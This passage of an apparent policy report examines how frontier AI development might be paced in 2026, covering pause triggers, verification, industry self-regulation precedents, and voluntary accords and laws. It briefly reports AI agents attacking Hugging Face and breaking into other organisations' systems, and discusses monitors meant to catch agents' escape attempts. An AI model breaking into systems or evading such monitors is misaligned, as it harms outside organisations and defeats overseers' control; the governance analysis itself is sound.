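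Developers and politicians proposed other triggers in 2026, but none is ready to use. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, because it finds that monitoring gets harder as models improve. It would measure progress partly by perplexity, but the figures it has published come from its own internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Amodei would have a qualified agency set capability thresholds that models could not pass without matching safety improvements, but he suggests no values. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI. Casar describes the target as AI too powerful for humans to control, but somebody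 would still have to decide which models that includes.

### When is an offer to stop credible?

Felstead, writing for the legal site Lawfare, described Anthropic as "prepared to halt development" of its most lucrative products if its competitors verifiably did the same. Anthropic was more cautious in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), writing "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if its closest rivals verifiably did the same. The offer depends on systems for checking this, which did not exist at the time.

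Anthropic's offer is a prediction about what it would do, and the company could keep its word by slowing down a little. The same essay explains that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who judges whether those conditions are met. The offer includes none of these, so a rival that wanted to accept would not know what to do.

The offer also carries little risk. If a company sees a 1% chance of its conditions being met, its expected loss from making the offer is only 1% of what it would lose by pausing, so an insincere company could make the same offer. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic made it about a week after filing confidential papers for its share sale, and that some observers wondered whether the company wanted to stir up excitement. In November, Amodei called pausing AI development infeasible, so he may not expect rivals to accept the offer.

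Anthropic could make its offer to pause more credible by naming the rivals it has in mind, the length of the pause and the evidence it would accept. Someone else should judge whether the conditions have been met, because a company that judges for itself can always find the evidence insufficient. If competition law allows it, Anthropic could also sign an assurance contract and leave it open for the others to sign. Its motives would then matter much less, because it would be bound once the last rival signed, even if its offer had been insincere.

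Spending money on verification before anyone else agrees is harder to fake than an offer. Anthropic has promised research on the systems a pause would need and has begun working with embedded evaluators. OpenAI instead wrote in November that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control. It asked other developers to make the same commitment but gave no test for whether a company had broken it.

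### What can outsiders check?

Proving that everyone is keeping an agreement is harder than noticing that someone has broken it, and Anthropic thinks even noticing is much harder with AI than with other technologies. Companies can hide training runs more easily than governments can hide missile silos, and the chips used for training have many legitimate uses. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes the proposed pause as an extremely complex process of arms control.

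| What to check | Who could check it | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Computing use | Chip makers and companies that rent out computing power | What the chips are doing |
| Training runs | Evaluators with access to the developer's systems | Runs on computers they don't know about |
| Internal use of a new model | Evaluators who can read its activity logs | Unlogged actions, and ideas that staff take from the model |
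| Whether the released model is the one that auditors tested | Auditors who can compare the two | Changes made after the comparison |

Computing use is the easiest of these to see from outside. Anthropic rents much of its computing power from Amazon and SpaceXAI, so those companies can measure how much it uses. Google runs its models on its own chips in its own data centres, so no outside supplier can measure its use in the same way.

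The number of chips in use doesn't show what they are being used for. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, notes that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. Satellites could count the missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit, but they can't measure how fast an AI is improving itself.

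Somebody therefore has to look inside the company to check training and internal use. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment on pace, and points to the supervisors who work inside some banks. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that such evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a developer follows its stated practices. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows that outsiders can sometimes establish in detail what a company's agents did.

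Evaluators see only what the company shows them, though, and even its own records may be incomplete, as with the monitoring flaw that METR and Redwood Research found at OpenAI. A company may also control what evaluators can publish, as Anthropic did when it removed findings from METR's study. If rivals can't learn what the evaluators found, they can't tell whether the conditions of an agreement have been met.

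A waiting period is probably one of the easier pace limits to check, because evaluators could see from the logs whether staff had used a new model too soon. But Amodei would exempt safety work, so the evaluators would have to decide what counts as safety work. Alaga and Schuett point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, makes models both safer and more capable.

Auditors also need to know that the model they tested is the one in use. The version of GPT-4 that outsiders tested in 2023 differed from the one OpenAI released. Alaga and Schuett suggest comparing how the tested and deployed models answer a secret set of questions, or having the company that supplies the computing power compare digital fingerprints of the two models' weights. Either method would have to be repeated whenever the developer updated the model.

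Several weak checks can add up to a strong one. If three independent checks each have a 40% chance of catching a secret training run, there is a 78% chance that at least one will catch it. In the five-developer example, the penalty needed to deter cheating then falls from 37.5 to 19.1. The gain is smaller if the checks share a blind spot, such as a data centre that no inspector knows about.

Progress in research methods is probably the hardest thing to check. During a pause, researchers could keep improving their techniques on small models, which need few chips, and then apply all the improvements at once when the pause ended. Alaga and Schuett warn that this could cause a sudden jump in capabilities.

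An agreement on AI could begin with what outsiders can already check, such as releases, the amount of computing power in use, and waiting periods at companies that admit evaluators. The 1963 nuclear test ban treaty followed a similar approach. It covered only the tests that other countries could detect from a distance, which were those in the atmosphere, in space and under water. But the United States and the Soviet Union went on testing underground for more than 25 years, and a limit on visible training could similarly push AI developers to compete through research that outsiders cannot see.

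## When has self-regulation restrained other industries?

Chemical companies, nuclear plant operators, stockbrokers and biologists have tried to police themselves, often after a disaster and usually hoping to avoid stricter laws. Nash, who surveyed trade associations' environmental codes, observes that such codes appear only in industries that citizens and governments consider unsafe or untrustworthy. Citizens and governments now see frontier AI that way too.

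### Chemical companies after Bhopal

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. It damaged the whole industry's reputation, because most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 the industry's American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and six codes of practice.

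The association required every member to take part, but companies were free not to join. The codes listed more than 100 practices but not the results they should achieve. One required "ongoing reduction" of waste but set no amount, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Members assessed themselves each year. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did so in the programme's first decade.

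In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, reduced pollution without formal penalties for non-compliance. They used the reports of toxic chemical releases that American law has required from factories since 1987. Their data cover 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same line of business.

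Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members. In one analysis, the yearly rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while the members' rate rose by about 2. *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses two problems that could explain this: adverse selection, in which a scheme attracts the companies that most need to hide a poor record, and moral hazard, in which companies make less effort after joining because nobody checks.

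The finding that members improved more slowly is uncertain. It lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, partly because few companies joined or left during the study. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, criticise the data on plants' output, because a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80. But their own analysis, which accounts for companies choosing whether to join, also found no evidence that membership reduced pollution.

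The programme may have done better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69%. Matching members' plants with similar ones gave a smaller estimate of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even the smaller figure implies savings of $180 million a year.

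The difference may arise because an accident can wreck a company's own plant and injure its own staff, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Companies therefore have more reason to follow advice about accidents. If the same is true of AI, developers will probably be more willing to share methods for containing their own agents than to make sacrifices for people outside the industry.

### What outside certification added

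The association made certification by outside auditors compulsory from 2005. By then, much of the programme had become a legal requirement. According to Quality Digest, 87% of Responsible Care went beyond legal requirements in 1988, but only 25% did by 2002.

Third-party certification made little measurable difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compares members' plants with others before and after certification began. It finds no discernible average effect on emissions across 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) applied a similar method to 1,136 plants in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* and found no significant effect on accidents.

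The auditors check whether a company has a system for setting and reviewing its goals, but don't require any particular level of emissions. An AI standard could fail in the same way if auditors only confirmed that each developer had followed its own safety framework.

Responsible Care did help its members in other ways. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company harmed other chemical companies more after a major industry crisis, but that this harm lessened after the programme began. *Does voluntary self-regulation provide regulatory relief?* (2018) finds that members also had fewer planned government safety inspections, and possibly more lenient ones. A weak scheme can therefore reduce the pressure for a stronger one.

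The American Chemistry Council's *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025) claims that members' emissions of hazardous air pollutants have fallen 6% since 2017. Without a comparison with non-members, this figure can't show that the programme caused the fall.

### Nuclear plants after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A panel set up by President Carter recommended that the industry create a body to raise its standards, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year, and every American nuclear plant operator joined. Its founding chairman said that an event at any plant would affect all the others, which made each operator "a hostage of each other licensee".

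INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes experienced staff on loan from other plants, who watch crews at work and compare what they see with the best practice elsewhere. INPO then grades the plant. It keeps the grades from the public, but chief executives learn how their plants compare, and the chief executive of a badly graded plant has to face the other chief executives.

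A poor INPO grade can raise a plant's insurance premiums. Federal law also makes every reactor owner pay part of the damages after a very large accident, so the owners in effect insure one another. Devanney, a blogger who thinks much more highly of INPO than of the federal regulator, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance, which would make membership mandatory in practice.

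INPO can turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has the power to close a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice shown the commission its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO rarely needs the commission's help, but plant managers know the commission could step in.

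American reactors have become much more reliable, going from about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 to about 90% since the early 2000s. None has had another accident as serious as Three Mile Island. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the main study of INPO, gives self-regulation much of the credit for the improvement in safety.

It is hard to tell how much credit INPO deserves. The commission also tightened its rules after the accident, crews gained experience, and owners earned more when their plants ran without interruption. Since every operator joined INPO at about the same time, researchers cannot compare members with non-members, a problem Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note in concentrated industries generally. INPO is also a main source of information about its own work. The government's latest report on nuclear safety, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The United States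 of America Tenth National Report* (2026), includes a section that INPO wrote.

The Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) argued that the industry could not be trusted to regulate itself and that the commission lacked the resources or commitment to regulate it. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. INPO had inspected that plant too. The case shows that the inspections could miss a serious danger, though it doesn't show that they were useless.

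### Stockbrokers under a private regulator

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that polices American stockbrokers, but its authority comes from the law. After the crash of 1929, Congress created a government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In 1938, Congress allowed brokers to form associations that would discipline their members under the SEC's supervision. FINRA took over this role in 2007, when the main association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange.

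Almost every firm that trades securities for the public must belong to FINRA. Unlike a chemical company in Responsible Care, a firm that dislikes FINRA's rules can't simply leave. FINRA examines firms' records, tests brokers before they may work, and can fine, suspend or expel firms and individuals. A broker it bars cannot work for any member firm. The SEC approves most of FINRA's rules, inspects its work and hears appeals against its decisions.

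FINRA also publishes brokers' disciplinary records, which the economists Egan, Matvos and Seru used to measure misconduct between 2005 and 2015. They found that 7% of financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that these advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. Public records and penalties evidently did not stop firms from hiring people with bad records. Nobody knows how much worse brokers would behave without FINRA, because it oversees almost all of them.

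Bernard Madoff, who had sat on the board of FINRA's predecessor, ran a fraud that both FINRA and the SEC missed until he confessed in 2008. FINRA said that he had run it through an advisory business outside its jurisdiction. Compulsory membership didn't help when the misconduct took place in a part of the business that the regulator didn't cover. An AI standard for released models would similarly miss what developers do with unreleased ones.

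### Biologists before Asilomar

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria. They used a species that lives in the human gut, and some feared that a modified strain might escape and spread drug resistance or cancer. Paul Berg put off one of his own experiments, and in July 1974 he led a group that published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the experiments they considered most dangerous.

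The scientists had no power to enforce this request, yet no laboratory is known to have ignored it. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, turned these ideas into binding guidelines for its grant holders in 1976.

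Several things made a pause easier for biologists than for AI developers. The biologists expected theirs to last only months, and it covered only some experiments. They and their colleagues would have been the first people infected by anything dangerous. They also depended on public grants, and feared that Congress would write harsher rules if they did nothing. A scientist who broke the moratorium would have gained little, since publishing the result would have revealed the breach.

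There was some commercial rivalry, though it was weak. Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, during the moratorium. Genentech, the first big company to use the method, was founded in 1976. Early in 1977, while laboratories were competing to copy the gene for insulin, a team in San Francisco used biological material that the government had not yet certified. The team later destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved material.

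Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. Asilomar fits this claim, although the insulin case suggests that scientists also bend the rules when they are close to success. Asilomar is weak evidence that restraint prevented any harm, because the research turned out to be safer than many had feared and the government soon relaxed its rules.

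### Which conditions did restraint need?

The table compares the four cases with frontier AI at the end of 2026.

| Scheme | Why one member's failure hurts the rest | Who can see members' conduct | Worst penalty | Public body behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Shared reputation | The public sees emissions; outside auditors have checked management since 2005 | Expulsion from the association | None |
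| INPO | Shared reputation and shared accident costs | Inspectors from INPO and other plants | Loss of insurance, or closure by the regulator | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| FINRA | Loss of investors' trust | FINRA's examiners; the public sees disciplinary records | A ban from the industry | SEC |
| Biologists' moratorium | Fear of an outbreak and of harsh laws | Colleagues and readers of journals | Loss of reputation, and from 1976 of grants | National Institutes of Health |
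| Frontier AI | Fear of a public backlash and regulation | Everyone sees releases; only some evaluators see inside | Mostly loss of reputation | No national regulator that must approve training |

When one company's accident can hurt a whole industry, companies have a reason to agree on standards, but the shared risk doesn't make them comply. Chemical companies were in this position after Bhopal and still achieved little on pollution. AI developers have been in a similar position since the summer of 2026, when several of their models broke into other organisations' systems. But no law makes them pay for one another's accidents, as reactor owners must. Such a law would give each developer a financial reason to care about its rivals' precautions.

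Inspection is harder in AI than in nuclear power. INPO can borrow inspectors from other plants because the plants historically had regional monopolies and little to hide from one another. AI developers have secrets to protect, so they need independent evaluators, who may know less about the latest systems than the developers' own staff do.

Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, by Andrew King, concludes that effective schemes rely on clear and impartial checks, and on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation. The four cases broadly support this, though the biologists are a partial exception because they followed their moratorium without inspectors, if only for a few months. When the White House commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered an oil-industry version of INPO in 2010, its co-chairman said that any such body would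 supplement strong federal regulation. The American Treasury's idea of a "FINRA for AI" would likewise put a government official above the industry's own body.

AI developers do have one advantage, their small number. About 90% of the companies that King and Lenox studied stayed out of Responsible Care, whereas an AI standard could cover most frontier development with fewer than ten signatories.

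But restraint appears to have held best where members weren't competing for customers. Nuclear operators mostly sold electricity at prices set by state regulators, and the biologists had nothing to sell yet, so neither group risked losing business to a rival by being careful. FINRA's members compete fiercely, and the law had to make membership compulsory. Even then, FINRA only regulates how they treat customers and the market. Of the four schemes, only the biologists' moratorium stopped work altogether, so these cases provide much more evidence about practice standards than about pace limits.

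### Do common standards protect incumbents?

Critics such as David Sacks suspect that leading developers want rules to keep smaller rivals out. A standard can do this without anyone intending it, because much of its cost doesn't depend on a company's size. Suppose an audit costs $20 million a year. At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would take in that much revenue in less than three hours, while a new company with yearly revenue of $100 million would spend a fifth of it on the audit.

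Europe's data protection law of 2018 offers some evidence for the objection. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that in the week after enforcement began, websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. The sites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, such as Google's, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, the area regulators watched most closely.

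FINRA had about 5,000 member firms in 2007 and about 3,300 in 2023. Compliance costs may have driven out some small brokers, but the financial crisis, mergers and falling commissions also contributed, so the decline alone is weak evidence that compliance costs were responsible.

Self-regulation in the chemical industry does not appear to have protected incumbents. Large companies were more likely to join Responsible Care, so they bore more of any costs, while most smaller rivals stayed out and kept operating. The rules on DNA research did not stop Genentech from becoming a major drug company either. Standards seem to protect incumbents mainly when newcomers must meet the same fixed costs before they can sell anything.

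A pace limit that applies only near the frontier should protect incumbents less, because it slows the leaders while smaller companies catch up. The leaders could still use it to their advantage if they chose the threshold at which it applies.

One safeguard is to stop companies from writing the rules they must follow. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, uses international accounting as the model. The accounting profession wrote its own standards from 1973, but the SEC refused to recognise them unless the body that wrote them changed. In 2001 the board became independent, and its members gave up their ties to firms and took salaries from a foundation they didn't control. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards. Gadinis wants a similar board for AI developers, with auditors who check that each company follows the standard. Developers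 would keep some influence over the rules, because the board would still need their technical knowledge, but they would no longer have the final say.

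## What do the agreements and laws of 2026 require?

Between July and December 2026, frontier developers signed or proposed several sets of voluntary commitments. The European Union and three American states had also passed laws covering frontier models. Almost all of these are practice standards, so a company could comply with all of them without promising to slow down.

### Tools for slowing down later

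On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. Its signatories include Amodei and two other Anthropic founders, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Willison, a software developer and blogger, later reported 1,324 signatures. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

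The employees asked the American government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz strongly endorses the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* but stresses that it concerns mechanisms for future coordination. Fortune (2026) called the language careful and slightly vague.

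The statement therefore binds nobody, not even its signatories. But it asks for research on verification, which every conditional commitment needs. Anthropic's offer to pause if its rivals verifiably do the same is worth little while nobody can verify a pause, so a company that wanted to make such offers credible would want governments to pay for that research.

### Amodei's three steps and his rivals' replies

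Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, goes further. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet, and he proposes three steps to prevent this.

1. Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators continuing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as the finished model.
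2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can check what the other does.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which doesn't slow AI development. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development, and said OpenAI would admit evaluators on similar terms. After a three-word endorsement, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. But a developer could still use a withheld model to build a better one, the process that worries Amodei most.

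Demis Hassabis published his own plan in July, while he was still running Google DeepMind. He proposed a standards body backed by the US government and funded by the industry, with a majority-independent board. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them to be sold in the United States. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the plan within a day.

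A 30-day test would delay customers' access to a model by a month at most, and the developer could train its next model in the meantime. Rivals may support such a plan more readily than a limit on training. Hassabis gave up day-to-day control in August and is now the chair of Google DeepMind, so his support for common standards is now weaker evidence of what Google will do.

In November, Amodei turned his proposals into five principles for legislation. Three are practice standards (risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators), and two are pace limits (speed limits on self-improvement and pacing of the frontier as a whole). Nobody had enacted either pace limit by early December.

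### The planned Standards Authority

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body to set standards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. It does not appear to have launched by early December.

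Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Its rules would cover pre-release tests, safety incident reporting and the certification of outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. They have not said how the body would enforce its standards.

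The companies based the plan on FINRA, which American stockbrokers have to join by law. Without government backing, an AI developer that disliked the Authority's standards could leave. On its own, the Authority could only expel a developer or publish its failures. Certifying auditors might still be useful, since rivals have more reason to believe an audit if the developer did not choose the auditor's standards.

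### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It creates no new legal requirements, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), from a conservative outlet, quotes its four layers of control. Each company promises to:

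- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and make sure they don't break into other systems;
- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and to fix any problems;
- have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the same controls;
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the work and receive the reports.

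The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology develops.

The outside auditor judges whether a company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". Suppose one developer designs a monitor to catch 99% of its agents' attempts to escape and another designs one to catch half. If both monitors perform as designed, both companies pass. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing. Certification in the chemical industry had the same weakness. The AI developers could correct it by agreeing on a minimum detection rate at their regular meetings.

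On 3 December, the signatories met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of 2026, and committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Their board committees "will aim" to meet by the same day to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These dates make the Accord easier to check than most voluntary promises. By February, journalists will be able to ask each company who its auditor is, but they may not learn what the auditor found, because the four layers require reports to the board but not to rivals or the public.

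Zuckerberg called the Accord "a significant positive step" two weeks after implying that the industry did not need to slow down. The two opinions don't conflict, since the Accord lets Meta decide how fast to move. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) interprets the Accord's terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and let companies police themselves.

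The White House has a second voluntary framework, for evaluating models before release, which officials reviewed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others in August. The White House decided not to publish the framework, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). A secret standard may make individual models safer, but it can do little to build trust between rivals, because a company that wasn't included in the review doesn't know what the others have promised.

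### Declarations in Paris and London

In November, six governments and ten AI companies signed the Paris call for AI safety and security. The companies, which include Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, promised to allow some independent testing, give early warning of dangers and shut down systems that go wrong. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign, and the signatories have not made clear how they would enforce the promises, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

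The promise to shut systems down is closer to a pause than anything in the Accord. But it applies to systems that have already failed, and each company presumably decides when its own system has failed.

King Charles III presented another set, the Dumfries House Principles, to executives from six large technology companies in London on 4 December. One principle is that developers and deployers should share a "proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that the principles are not meant to shape future regulation. But the British government separately wants to use its G20 presidency to build a coalition of countries willing to regulate.

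Anthropic and OpenAI have joined or helped plan the Accord, the Paris call and the Standards Authority. Google has taken part in all but the Paris call, and Meta has signed only the Accord. Each company can therefore choose the promises it finds easiest to keep, which weakens any claim that the industry has adopted a common standard.

### The laws already on the books

The EU AI Act of 2024 covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. About 2,900 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed could do that many in 100 days. A company whose model exceeds this threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must then test the model, reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

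The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large developer, the maximum fine is about 11 days' revenue, which it might accept to stay ahead. But the Commission can also make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which is the strongest sanction in any of the instruments discussed here. This power mostly covers models on the European market, because the Act exempts research and development before that point.

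California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, has a higher threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. Its main duties apply to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident.

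California's law makes it illegal for a company to violate its own framework, which turns some voluntary promises into legal duties. But the company still writes the framework and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law could also discourage ambitious promises, since a vague framework is harder to violate. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

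The definition of an incident is also narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Such an attack would probably be reportable only if the state could show that the model had deceived its developer in a way that materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It largely follows California's approach but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeated violations. The version the legislature first passed, in June 2025, would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law relies on disclosure instead. Amodei describes Illinois's law as a transparency law too. Australia announced its own plan in November 2026, but it imposes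 no duties until it becomes law.

| Instrument | Whom it covers | What triggers a duty | Who checks | What breach costs | Does it limit pace? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nobody; it is a request to the American government | Nothing | Nobody | Nothing | No, but it asks for tools that could |
| Amodei's first step | Anthropic, and OpenAI by its own promise | Nothing; access is continuous | Embedded evaluators | Reputation | No |
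| Amodei's second and third steps | Nobody yet | Not yet agreed | Not yet agreed | Not yet agreed | They would |
| Standards Authority (planned) | Companies that join | Release of a model, or an incident | Certified auditors | Not set out | Not in the reported plans |
| White House Accord | Six American companies | Training or deploying a frontier model | Internal team, outside auditor and board | Reputation | No |
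| Paris call | Ten companies and six governments | Testing, warnings and failures | Some independent testers | Not set out | No, apart from shutting down failing systems |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based | For systemic risk, usually 10²⁵ calculations | European Commission | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; withdrawal | No, but it can keep a model off the market |
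| California | Mainly developers with over 10²⁶ calculations and $500 million in revenue | Release, internal use or an incident | State emergency office and attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
| New York (from January 2027) | Similar to California | Similar to California | State financial regulator's new office and attorney general | Up to $1 million, or $3 million if repeated | No |
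| Illinois | Frontier developers | Transparency duties | State authorities | Set by the state | No |
| Australia's plan | Nobody until it becomes law | Nothing yet | Nobody yet | Nothing yet | Not yet |

### Could any of these slow the race?

The last column shows that no agreement or law in force changes a developer's reasons for racing. The Accord, the Paris call and the state laws might well make racing safer, and publishing more about risks might eventually make it easier to agree on a pace limit. But if one developer holds back, none of these measures protects it from competitors that don't.

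The American government has restrained individual developers without using any of these agreements or laws. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Fortune reports that OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers because officials found that it had similar capabilities. The government can therefore stop a release faster than the Commission can, even though the Accord doesn't give the government that power.

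These measures are a poor substitute for a common rule. A developer cannot plan around a threshold that officials have not published, and restricting one company helps its rivals unless the restriction also applies to them. The measures also covered access to finished models but not the training of new ones.

Trump does not want to make such restraint routine. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026) reports that he rejects fears of losing control over AI and insists that the country must not slow its development. He calls the Accord morally binding. His AI task force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, is meant to coordinate federal efforts to keep America in the lead. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter in mid-October. The vice president said that the administration preferred working with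 AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

The fear of losing to China is a serious argument against American companies pausing alone for long. It is a much weaker argument against a short pause, because they can slow down by as much as their lead without falling behind. It is no reason to oppose minimum security standards, because a model that thieves can steal helps China too.

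The state laws may not survive in their present form. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy of light regulation. If the task force succeeded, the United States would lose its only binding rules written for frontier developers.

### Chinese developers, open weights and newcomers

No Chinese company signed the Accord or is among the three planning the Standards Authority. Hassabis wanted his standards to apply to frontier models from every country, but he did not explain how an American body would get DeepSeek or Zhipu AI to submit theirs. According to TechCentral, Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, argues that security comes from broad access rather than technological barriers. A company that holds this view would see little reason to withhold a powerful model.

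Since 2023, China has generally required companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public to assess its security and register their algorithms if the service could influence public opinion. These rules mainly concern content, and like the American laws, they don't limit how fast capabilities may grow.

The two governments also disagree about who should write international rules. In July 2025, China proposed a global AI cooperation organisation, to be based in Shanghai. In February 2026, Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, told a summit in New Delhi that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). He said bureaucracy and central control would keep the technology from improving people's lives. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) found that the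 two countries were moving further apart by July.

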